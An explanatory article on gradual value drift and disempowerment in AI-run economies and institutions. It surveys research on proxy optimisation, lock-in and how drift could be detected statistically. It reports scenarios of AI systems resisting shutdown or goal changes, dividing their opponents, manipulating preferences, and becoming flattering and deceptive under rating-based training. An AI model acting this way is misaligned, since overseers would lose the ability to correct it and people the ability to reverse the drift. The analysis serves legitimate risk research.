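# Detecting gradual value drift in economies and institutions run by AI, and whether markets correct or amplify it

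## What does it mean for an AI-run economy or institution to drift from human values?

Value drift is a gradual shift in what a system's decisions promote, away from what the people it serves want. The system may be a single AI model, a company, a government agency or a whole market. Alignment is the degree to which such a system produces what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" in this broad sense, for institutions as well as software, and several later works start from it.

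An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, pricing or approving, on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. A shopper who lets an assistant order groceries is a principal, and so is a bank that lets a model approve its loans. One such delegation changes little. The worry is that firms and agencies will make thousands of them and the results will shift gradually, with no single failure to point to.

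### Three things people mean by drift

Outcomes can drift away from what people want even when their preferences don't change. For example, a family might want cheap, healthy food and have an AI shopping assistant that tries to lower the weekly bill by finding a slightly cheaper substitute each time. Every swap looks fine, but after a year the cupboard is full of food that nobody in the family would have chosen. The bill was a proxy, a measurable quantity that an agent pursues in place of a goal that is hard to measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone makes it a target. The problem is much older than AI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the example of a police force reducing reported crime without preventing crime.

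Outcomes can also drift from human values through externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, people who live near a depot put up with noise so that other people's parcels arrive overnight. An AI agent can serve its own principal perfectly and still add to that noise.

Preferences themselves can also change. Someone who discusses a job offer with a chatbot every evening may come to care more about a career and less about living near family, and then be content with a choice they would have refused a year earlier. There is some experimental evidence that this is possible. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that a conversation of at most ten minutes with an AI shifted people's reported value priorities toward personal focus by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with a control condition in which the AI was not interactive.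 The AI acted as a thinking partner, without naming any values or pushing in any direction. The shift was temporary, and the experiment leaves open whether years of such conversations would change people's priorities permanently.

A change in preferences does not prove harm. Values differ between generations and shift as people age, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, and this was true long before chatbots existed. Keeping preferences fixed also carries risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the possibility that an assistant that treats its current picture of a user's preferences as a fixed target could tie that user to older values while the rest of society moves on.

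This kind of drift is hard to assess because people judge a change by the values they hold after it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls cultural drift self-concealing because people may never feel the loss that would make them resist. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people sometimes regret what they came to want. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes preferences but hold that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. This gives observers at least one reference point that does not move with opinion.

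Finally, people can lose influence while outcomes still please them. In a town whose planning office runs on AI, for example, permits might arrive in a day and the streets might be clean, but nothing residents say at the monthly public meeting changes the plan. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economic version, called relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy or grow wealthier while their share of economic influence shrinks, and the growth in wealth hides the change. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia run by benevolent machines.

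If everyone is happy, this is not drift on a strict reading, or not yet, because the decisions still promote what people want. But the residents have lost the means to object later. If the plan turns bad in ten years, they may be in lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if they come to reject it.

Researchers also use "value drift" in a much narrower sense. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies it to simulated personas, characters that a language model plays, and counts how many of them move away from the value position they took in their first two conversations. On the stricter of its two scoring schemes, 1.9% of personas drifted with the most stable model and 6.4% with the least stable. These figures describe how well a model stays in character. One result is still a caution for AI-run economies and institutions, because the values of the simulated population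 as a whole came out distorted even though few individual personas had drifted.

### What has kept economies and states responsive to people

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee in a rich country to explain why economies serve people as well as they do. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all helped produce the cup, most of them for their own benefit, and the customer can pay for it because the customer also does paid work. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers' earnings have stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, so people account for most of the demand and most of the supply.

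Explicit control and implicit alignment both keep the coffee trade in line with what people want. Explicit control is deliberate human steering, such as voting, buying, striking, suing or regulating. Coffee drinkers can boycott a brand over its treatment of growers, and the growers can refuse to pick. Implicit alignment is the responsiveness a system has because it depends on people's labour, spending and cooperation. A coffee company that has never faced a boycott still has to offer wages that workers will accept and a drink that customers like. Buying is explicit control when a customer picks a brand to reward its ethics, but it contributes to implicit alignment when the customer just wants a nice coffee.

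Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit force more important and harder to appreciate, because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. They make the same argument about the state. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and officials can delay carrying out an order or refuse it. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to be less accountable to their people. The comparison is only suggestive, since even an oil state has to staff its ministries and army with people.

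If AI takes over the work, then by default money stops flowing mainly to workers. With less income they have less to spend, so they lose influence over the market as both workers and consumers. Explicit control also weakens, because a strike means little to an employer who can hire AI workers instead. The argument assumes that AI will replace human thinking across nearly all tasks, whereas earlier machines replaced it in narrow ones and left people to move into other jobs. It also depends on what governments do. A universal basic income could keep household spending up, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its taxes, which would shift the vulnerability from the economy to politics.

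### How the whole can drift while every part obeys

Gradual drift is mainly a systemic risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use this term for risks that grow out of the way AI fits into a larger society and can arise without any single AI behaving badly. They distinguish these risks from misuse, where people set out to do harm with AI, and from misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its principal never intended. Misalignment in a single system is the more familiar worry, and although it may be hard to fix, investigators can at least look for the faulty system. Grey and Segerie add that most real cases mix these causes.

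In a hypothetical city, a landlord's AI agent is instructed to fill flats at the best rent, a bank's agent lends to whichever building offers the safest repayment, and the city's agent approves the projects that bring in the most tax. The landlord's agent reports that small, expensive flats earn the most, so the bank's agent finances more of them and the city's agent approves them. Ten years later, families with children have left the centre. None of the agents' principals asked for this, yet an auditor who inspected each agent separately would find it following its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues write that systems can drift collectively "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals."

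Keeping a person in every office would not necessarily prevent drift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI whose output expresses different values than a purely human team's would. If the mixed teams are cheaper or more capable, they would still win business, and economically important work would move away from human values even though people remain on the payroll. This is a conditional argument about competition, not a finding about existing teams.

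Kulveit and colleagues call the large-scale version gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power by AI. They build the case from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with human preferences today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Explicit human action keeps them aligned, and so does their reliance on human labour and thinking.
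3. If they come to rely on people less, both of these supports weaken, and outcomes may drift further from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it elsewhere, as when a rich industry buys influence over its regulator.
6. If misalignment grows across several systems at once, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

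The argument depends mostly on the third claim. The sixth is a forecast, and a reader can accept the first four without it. The support is historical and economic reasoning rather than experiments, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

Critics mainly doubt that people would let the drift happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, organised resistance and changes in public mood, any of which could halt or reverse the drift. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and other checks between systems and give reasons to expect them to fail. But they do not model the resistance, and Jedlička's historical analogies, which he himself calls mainly heuristic, cannot establish how strong it would be either.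 Carl Shulman made a related point years earlier in a comment on Christiano's post. He thought the in-between condition was unstable. If he is right, slow drift would be temporary, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo most of the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the present generation of AI. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed the erosion of "our core values" by evolutionary development among the threats to humanity's future. Bostrom reasoned that the activities people value may not be the most productive ones, so anyone who spends resources on them would lose relative share or, worse, go extinct. In 2019, Christiano applied the worry to machine learning, describing institutions that are guided by proxies. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorted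 dangers to whole societies by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm and whether those actors are united and act on purpose. One of its scenarios is a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other until they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) introduced the terms "decisive" for a risk that arrives as one overwhelming event and "accumulative" for one that builds up from smaller harms until they cross a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) then joined the economy, culture and the state in a single argument centred on the dependence of institutions on people.

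### Were institutions ever aligned, and with whose values?

One objection is that institutions were never closely aligned with human values, since governments wage wars and industries poison rivers without AI. 80,000 Hours accepts these examples but answers that, on the whole, humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived, so its institutions must serve it on net. This is a fair point about outcomes, but it is weaker evidence that institutions caused them, because longer lives might owe more to antibiotics than to any government's need for taxpayers.

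Kulveit and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about how well present systems are aligned. Their first claim calls these systems "fairly aligned", while a footnote mentions only "some degree of alignment". The argument for drift needs only the weaker claim, because some alignment has to exist before it can weaken. Even the worst regimes in history needed people to run them, which set some limit on how badly they could treat everyone and still last. AI could remove that limit. The objection that present institutions are already poorly aligned has more force when applied to repair. If legislatures and courts already respond poorly to the public, the people who would have to correct AI-driven drift start with poor tools. Drift is also harder to identify when the comparison is with flawed human institutions rather than ideal ones. Christiano expected "legitimate arguments" over whether the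 purposes of AI systems were really much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

People disagree about values, but a claim of drift rarely needs a complete ranking of every possible society. It needs a group of people, a date and an outcome they can assess. Under Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) concludes that humanity has no coherent overall objective for an AI to depart from. Still, in the made-up city, the families who left have a clear complaint, though the landlords may have none. Anyone who claims to have measured drift there should state whose wishes served as the baseline, and when.

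Movement away from what people want is not always a loss. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that human preferences often push societies toward dysfunction, even when they are coherent and locally legitimate, and that AI should not follow the aggregate of those preferences. Kulveit and colleagues leave aside whether today's institutions are just, and "drift" is best read as a similarly neutral description of movement relative to somebody's wishes. For example, a town that wanted to keep outsiders from renting there might find that its AI-run housing office had stopped turning them away. This would be value drift by the definition above, and plenty of people would welcome it.

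## How can decisions that each look sensible add up to drift?

The best-known explanation is that trial and error works on goals that people can measure quickly and easily. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaign can try many messages and send more of the ones that work on people like Bob. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects AI to widen a gap that already exists. People would get much better at persuading each other and increasing their wealth on paper, but would progress more slowly in finding out what is true and keeping real control over resources.

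Christiano describes what would happen if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its principal wants. Firms and governments would try to use AI by giving it proxies for what they want. Profit, for example, tracks value to customers fairly well at first, but under enough pressure, the easiest ways to raise it include manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People notice the early cases and respond by improving the measure or banning the practice. As the economy grows more complex, these fixes become too hard for humans to work out, so people hand the job to AI, which also learns from something measurable. Christiano thought it more likely than not that researchers would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

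American police departments had a version of this problem without AI. CompStat is a management system that tracks crime and police activity, and its numbers influenced officers' pay and promotion. According to *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), cities became much safer at first, but officers later began to under-report crime. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. If they are right, the proxy showed about twice the real improvement.

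### A worked example

Suppose a clinic divides 10 hours of staff time between appointments (x hours) and follow-up calls (y hours). Both have diminishing returns, so we model their true value to patients as √x + √y. The clinic's software counts only appointments, so it maximises the proxy √x.

| Hours on appointments, follow-up | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
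| 7, 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value also rises at first, because the clinic was holding too few appointments, so a manager who reviewed the first change would be right to approve it. After (5, 5), each extra appointment harms patients more through lost follow-up than it helps them, but the software's score keeps improving. The early success gives everyone a reason to trust the proxy just before it stops tracking true value.

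*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a lowest possible level. An optimiser is given a proxy that depends on only some of them. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the optimiser could still raise its score by shifting resources from an unmeasured attribute to a measured one.

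This does not yet prove harm, since the unmeasured attributes might matter little. The second theorem covers cases where, for any chosen level of true value, all states beyond some distance are either infeasible or below that level. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states above each level is compact. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, one can construct an incomplete proxy and a path of optimisation along which true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

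They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes, so choosing a better pair doesn't solve the problem. The example is a calculation, not data from a real platform.

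### When proxies fail and when they do not

The condition that an attribute can fall far enough matters because the clinic can't spend less than zero hours on follow-up, so patients lose at most 1.22 compared with the start. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that, with such a floor, optimising can even leave people better off than before. For example, if the clinic began with one hour on each task and eight hours idle, true value would be 2. Moving to (10, 0) would raise it to 3.16, because putting the idle hours into the first task adds more value than dropping follow-up removes.

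Neth also considers the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can fail there too. He proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance holds when every best affordable state keeps at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present.
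- Actual Balance holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today, and every affordable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

The clinic meets both conditions when it starts at (3, 7). It meets only Minimal Balance when it starts with eight idle hours. It would meet neither if an hour of appointments were always worth twice an hour of follow-up, because spending all ten hours on appointments would then be the right choice.

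Actual Balance seems plausible for most institutions, since few of them have already cut everything they don't measure to the minimum. But these results concern the long run and, as Neth says, give no rate, so we can't use them to predict whether a decline will take a year or a century. They also assume one optimiser with one proxy, while an economy contains many optimisers, whose proxies may leave out different things.

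A proxy can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a decision-maker whose proxy gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for a step towards it. Reaching the final goal commits the decision-maker to a long time in an ordinary state, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate step, which earns more reward on average. Similarly, if a charity gave its AI fund-raiser some credit for money in the bank, the money might never be spent.

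One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an optimiser that wastes nothing improves true value, at least over small changes, if its proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At (3, 7), a little more time is worth 0.29 per hour on appointments and 0.19 on follow-up, so the clinic should count appointments. At (5, 5), both are worth 0.22, and the clinic should stop shifting time to appointments. Changing the proxy works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

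It also assumes that someone can compare the value of appointments with the value of follow-up, and Neth objects that people use proxies precisely because they can't make such comparisons. He suggests that they instead stop optimising when things get worse and look for a better proxy. They would then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that is hard to tell if the harm arrives late or has several possible causes.

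### Would people just stop using a bad proxy?

Grue_Slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* at the end of the 2010s, but did not claim that any was decisive. Grue_Slinky is a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk.

The first is that people have handled similar problems before. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He used it to plan his diet, and the computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky thinks this is typical, because people try a new method on everything and soon find where it doesn't work.

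Someone on the forum replied that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas an AI agent may act before anyone reviews its plan. The error in Dantzig's case was also absurd, and he would have had to drink the vinegar himself. The clinic's error would be small each month and would affect patients, who don't run the software. The history of computing is good evidence that people catch obvious failures, but weaker evidence that they catch gradual ones that harm someone else.

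Grue_Slinky's second objection is that nobody could yet see the predicted drift, although machine learning was already widely used. Someone replied that AI still had a very minor economic role, while Christiano's scenario applies when AI runs most of the economy. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a lack of visible drift should be stronger evidence against the prediction as AI takes on more work. Other people thought the drift had already begun. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked in a comment whether Christiano's post simply described current events. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has argued that recommendation algorithms make people's views more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. Clarke repeats Russell's claim but gives no measurement of the effect.

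The third objection is that machine learning has many weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data and being poor at identifying causes, so it is unclear why difficulty with unmeasurable goals deserves special attention. Tobias Baumann, a researcher who commented on Christiano's post, made the related point that human organisations also chase what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to have this weakness. He was describing methods that try many things and do more of what works.

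Jan Kulveit, later a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the same comments that human values might be combinations of measurable goals and complex models of the world, in which case proxies could capture them.

Baumann's objection is the most serious of these. People can now give language models instructions in ordinary words, without specifying a score. However, developers still train these models partly on human ratings, and Neth cites studies in which this made models flattering and deceptive because users liked such responses. The proxy problem therefore remains, but better training methods could reduce it.

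### How drift spreads between the economy, the state and culture

Other institutions can limit the damage from a bad proxy in one clinic or company, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also carry harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An industry that profits from replacing workers with AI could also pay for lobbying and advertising, obtain weaker rules and then earn more money to spend on both. Nobody would need to plan this, because each company would only be protecting its own business.

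Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, the state and culture face similar pressures at the same time. Companies want lower costs, governments want to keep up with rival countries, and some people who have close relationships with AI want less stigma. If all three drift together, none is in a good position to correct the others.

Kulveit and colleagues show that the effects could reinforce each other, but they do not estimate how strongly, so their argument leaves open whether feedback would make drift somewhat worse or uncontrollable. Suppose each unit of drift in the economy or politics causes half a unit in the other. An initial unit in the economy then leads to another 0.25 units there, then about 0.06, and the economy's total levels off at about 1.33. If each unit instead caused more than one unit in the other, drift would keep growing until something outside the feedback loop stopped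 it.

They also argue that attempts to fix one system can shift the burden to another. For example, a universal basic income would keep households spending, but citizens would lose the influence they have over the state as taxpayers, and the state would gain economic influence over them.

Oil-funded rentier states suggest what might follow. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways oil money can weaken accountability. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal.

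The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income if they exist before it arrives. Many countries that adopt AI would start with such institutions. But even Norway needs people to staff its government. If AI did that work too, a government would depend on its citizens much less than any oil state does today.

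How governments redistribute money probably matters too. The state has more leverage over people who receive a payment that parliament can cut every year than over people who own shares in AI companies outright, although the owners still rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Shifting a burden to another institution can also be an improvement if that institution works well.

Attempts to protect culture can shift the burden too. A government could restrict manipulative AI content, but that would give it more control over what citizens read and hear. Giving voters more power over the government would help check that control, but would also make the government more vulnerable to any manipulation that had already changed voters' opinions.

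### Why people might be unable to reverse it

Drift that people can reverse is much less serious than lock-in. Clarke thought Christiano had not explained why people would fail to reverse it, and proposed five mechanisms. Three of them mainly cause delay:

1. Short-term incentives: organisations that refuse to use AI on measurable goals fall behind those that do, even if all of them would be better off with a shared limit.
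2. Regulatory capture: people who profit from the AI systems lobby against restrictions. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
3. Genuine ambiguity: it is unclear whether the change is bad, because the available numbers are improving and critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.

The other two could make the situation permanent:

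4. Dependency: people can't stop using AI without severe disruption, partly because they have lost the skills to replace it. Clarke compares this to giving up electricity and adds that a society with AI doctors might close most of its medical schools.
5. Opposition by the AI systems: switching off a system, or changing its goal, lowers its score on the current goal, so the system may act to prevent the change.

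How far the opposition goes depends on how general the AI is and how long-term its goals are. Clarke gives the example of an AI police service that minimises complaints before the end of each day. It has no reason to run a long campaign to change public opinion, but it might offer better protection to people who agree not to complain. A more general system with long-term goals could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better AI.

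Clarke's closest historical comparison is the British colonisation of New Zealand, where he finds short-term incentives, ambiguity and opposition. In 1769 only the Māori lived there. Each tribe gained by trading land for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but together the tribes lost control of the country. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money.

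The situation was also ambiguous. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade made the Māori richer at first. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep their position. By 1872, the British had substantial influence over the country's future.

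The case shows how a series of reasonable trades can lead to a loss of control that the losers can't undo. Its final stage resembles gradual drift less, because the British had a government and an army that could act together, whereas gradual disempowerment needs no such coordination. Clarke also finds no dependency or regulatory capture there, which matters because Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Clarke's post, considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in. Clarke does find dependency in the spread of farming, since communities that had grown larger and forgotten how to hunt and gather could not easily go back.

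He chose these cases because the mechanisms operated in them, and he says future work should look for cases where they did not. The phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer would be a good candidate, because governments agreed to it even though manufacturers had a financial interest in those chemicals.

Unlike all these examples, AI might help people undo the damage, including by building better-aligned AI. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, therefore expected any middle period of slow drift to be short. Shah also expected this kind of drift to be solved by default, since AI could improve human reasoning as well as compete with it. Shulman allowed for one lasting mixture, though, in which AI takes over some countries while others solve the problem and remain under human control.

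A pseudonymous commenter, SoerenMind, replied that partly aligned systems might also pursue the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan would therefore work best if people could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would already be fairly easy. Repair also takes more than a technical solution, because a company that profits from a bad proxy might have access to better-aligned AI and choose not to use it. This is the incentive problem Clarke describes.

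Christiano accepted that the middle period could be short. If people in 2050 have technology on the scale of a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, they may not care much what happened in 2048. He focused on the middle period because he thought it was the last time people could change the outcome.

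## Why is slow, spread-out drift hard to notice?

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their ability to shape the future. He thinks the loss could feel like a convenience or a relief, because each decision to hand something to AI may make perfect sense.

Suppose a country's benefits agency lets AI decide claims. Over the years the AI becomes stricter with people in unusual circumstances, whom an experienced official would have helped. Nobody ordered the change, it doesn't affect most claimants, and each year's decisions look much like the previous year's.

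### No outside reference point

Kulveit and colleagues point out that many social systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment, as a standard weight provides for a scale. We could compare a benefits agency with its own past, but if it rejects more claims than it did ten years ago, the reason might be the AI, a new law or more fraud. We could also compare it with another country's agency, but that agency has different laws and may use the same AI, so it could have drifted in the same way.

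People can detect drift without knowing how well the agency served them at the start, as long as the error in their measure stays the same. A scale that always reads two kilos too high, for example, still shows whether someone is gaining weight.

Some losses never appear in the data, though. Boudreaux describes agenda control, in which AI determines which options people see without casting a vote. A minister might choose happily among three reforms that an AI system drafted, with no record of a fourth that the minister would have preferred. A researcher who compared the minister's choice with the three options would find nothing wrong.

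### Headline figures that keep rising

Kulveit and colleagues expect that an economy could look healthy by traditional measures while it drifts. GDP, for example, adds up the market value of what a country produces, regardless of whom it serves. Suppose 95% of output goes to households and shrinks by 0.5% a year, while 5% goes to AI operations, such as computing infrastructure that serves other AI systems, and grows by 10% a year. GDP then rises every year and is about 20% higher after two decades, although households receive almost 10% less. Separate figures for household consumption would show the fall, but it is harder to know in advance which separate figures to watch.

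The figures could also look good because AI systems pursue the figures themselves rather than what they are meant to measure. Clarke expects reported security, healthcare statistics, life satisfaction and GDP to look great for this reason. At the benefits agency, the AI might cut the average waiting time by quickly rejecting complicated claims. The minister would then cite the shorter wait as evidence that the AI works well.

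Genuine success would also make the figures rise. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI-run government could bring less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. If good and bad figures both counted as signs of drift, no evidence could count against it. A better test is to compare the figures an AI system pursues with related ones it does not, such as how often courts overturn the agency's rejections.

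### A weak signal in noisy data

Suppose a panel of citizens reads a sample of the agency's decisions each year and scores them from 0 to 100 on how well they match what the public wants. The true score falls by b = 0.5 points a year. Chance variation in the sample and in the panel's mood adds random error with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points.

A statistician can fit a straight line through n yearly scores and ask whether its slope differs from zero. The standard error of the slope is about σ × √(12/n³). To have an 80% chance of detecting the trend at the 5% significance level, the true slope must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives

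n ≈ (12 × 2.8² × (σ/b)²)^(1/3).

For the agency, this is about 11 years, by which time the score has fallen five to six points. A minister who serves four years sees a fall of about two points, no larger than the typical random error in a single year.

Slower drift takes longer to detect, but it does less damage before then. If the score fell by 0.25 points a year, detection would take about 18 years, and the score would have fallen about 4.5 points by then. Slow drift is therefore a problem mainly when something else happens before it is detected, such as the agency losing the last officials who know how to decide claims by hand.

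The 11-year estimate is also optimistic in some ways. The formula assumes that errors in different years are independent, but a recession can lower the scores for several years in a row. With a correlation of 0.5 between one year's error and the next, the wait rises to roughly 16 years. The estimate also assumes that the panel starts work before the drift begins and keeps its method unchanged.

### Many small shifts in many places

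Now suppose the agency has 400 local offices and tests each one separately. In every office, decisions have shifted by 0.2 standard errors of that office's test. At the 5% level, about 20 of the 400 tests would raise an alarm by chance if there were no drift, and about 22 would with this drift. An inspector who visited the offices that raised alarms would find nothing unusual and might reasonably conclude that the alarms were false.

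Pooling the results works much better. If the errors are independent, the average across 400 offices has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. The average shift of 0.2 is then four standard errors from zero (z = 4), which would almost never happen by chance. So people can still find drift that is spread over many places, provided someone has the data from all of them.

The result changes if the errors are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two offices, the standard error of the average becomes

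√((1 + 399 × 0.05)/400) ≈ 0.23,

and z falls to about 0.9, far below the usual threshold of 1.96. More offices would hardly help, because z stays below 0.9 however many there are. A correlation this small could easily arise if all the offices used the same survey company or went through the same recession. It could also come from a shared bias, an error that many AI systems make in the same direction, if an AI model helped to score the decisions.

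A comparison group can remove much of the shared error. If 200 of the offices had kept human officials, and the shared error affected both groups equally, the difference between the groups would give a z of about 2, which is just enough to detect the drift. The comparison becomes impossible once every office uses AI, but a government could preserve it for a few years by introducing AI to the offices at different times, in random order.

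### Standards that move with the thing they measure

The panel's expectations may also change. People who have dealt with a strict agency for years may come to regard strictness as normal. If their standards shift enough to hide 90% of the drift, the reported score falls by only 0.05 points a year while the true score falls by 0.5. The same formula then gives a wait of about 53 years before the drift is detected, by which time the true score has fallen by about 27 points.

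One remedy is to keep old decisions and mix them, unlabelled, with new ones. After ten years, a panel with lower standards would rate the old decisions about 4.5 points higher than the original panel did, which would show that the standards had moved. Comparing the later panel's ratings of the old and new decisions would show the full five points of drift.

The remedy assumes that the original standard was the right one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where this is unclear. AI developers usually represent a person's preferences as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and assume that it stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the rule change, including in response to what the AI does. They focus on what an AI system should optimise, but a statistician who builds an index of public satisfaction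 also has to choose whether to treat preferences as fixed.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first exposure at −100 under his original preferences, but values each later one at +100 once he has changed. Over three or more rounds, a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time does best by converting him. An annual satisfaction survey would show one bad year followed by many good ones.

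Judging by Bob's original preferences would avoid this result, but it would also count any later change of mind as a loss, even one he reached through education. An AI system that serves only a person's initial preferences may even act to keep the person from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Asking people again each year may not help, because someone whose preferences are locked in will sincerely say they want things to stay as they are.

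Another standard is what people would have wanted without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how someone's preferences develop with the AI to how they would develop if it did nothing. With a new chatbot, researchers can approximate this by studying people who don't use it. In a country where AI helps write the news and teach the children, there may be no such people left, just as the benefits agency would have no human-run offices left to compare with.

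The most cautious standard Carroll and colleagues propose is unambiguous desirability. A system meets it if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having the AI do nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to hold. An index built on this rule would rarely give false reassurance, but in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment and find that each one either risks influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

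They also note that their mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. Bob's numbers could equally describe a pupil who hates the first month of violin lessons and loves every month after that, and in that case the influence can seem welcome. A survey can therefore show that preferences changed, but people still need to know how those preferences changed before calling it drift.

Researchers could at least report results under both the old and the new standards. If people judge the agency worse by both what they wanted ten years ago and what they want now, the case for drift is strong. If the two standards give different results, that is also a finding. It also helps to record what people want before AI can affect it. Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before he asks a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Officials at the agency could likewise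 judge a sample of claims before consulting a model.

### Drift in a whole culture

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that the standards of whole societies have been drifting for more than a century, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. He compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough. Three hundred years ago, competition between hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures provided that correction. War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that had adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours replaced them.

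Hanson thinks this correction has largely stopped. Most of those cultures have merged, first into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth also mean that cultures rarely die out. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and activists push for large changes in values. He sees low fertility as the most plausible result.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean movement away from what helps a culture survive and grow. That differs from value drift, since people may have small families because they want them. His standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it can't shift as opinions do, but it measures survival and leaves out most of what people value.

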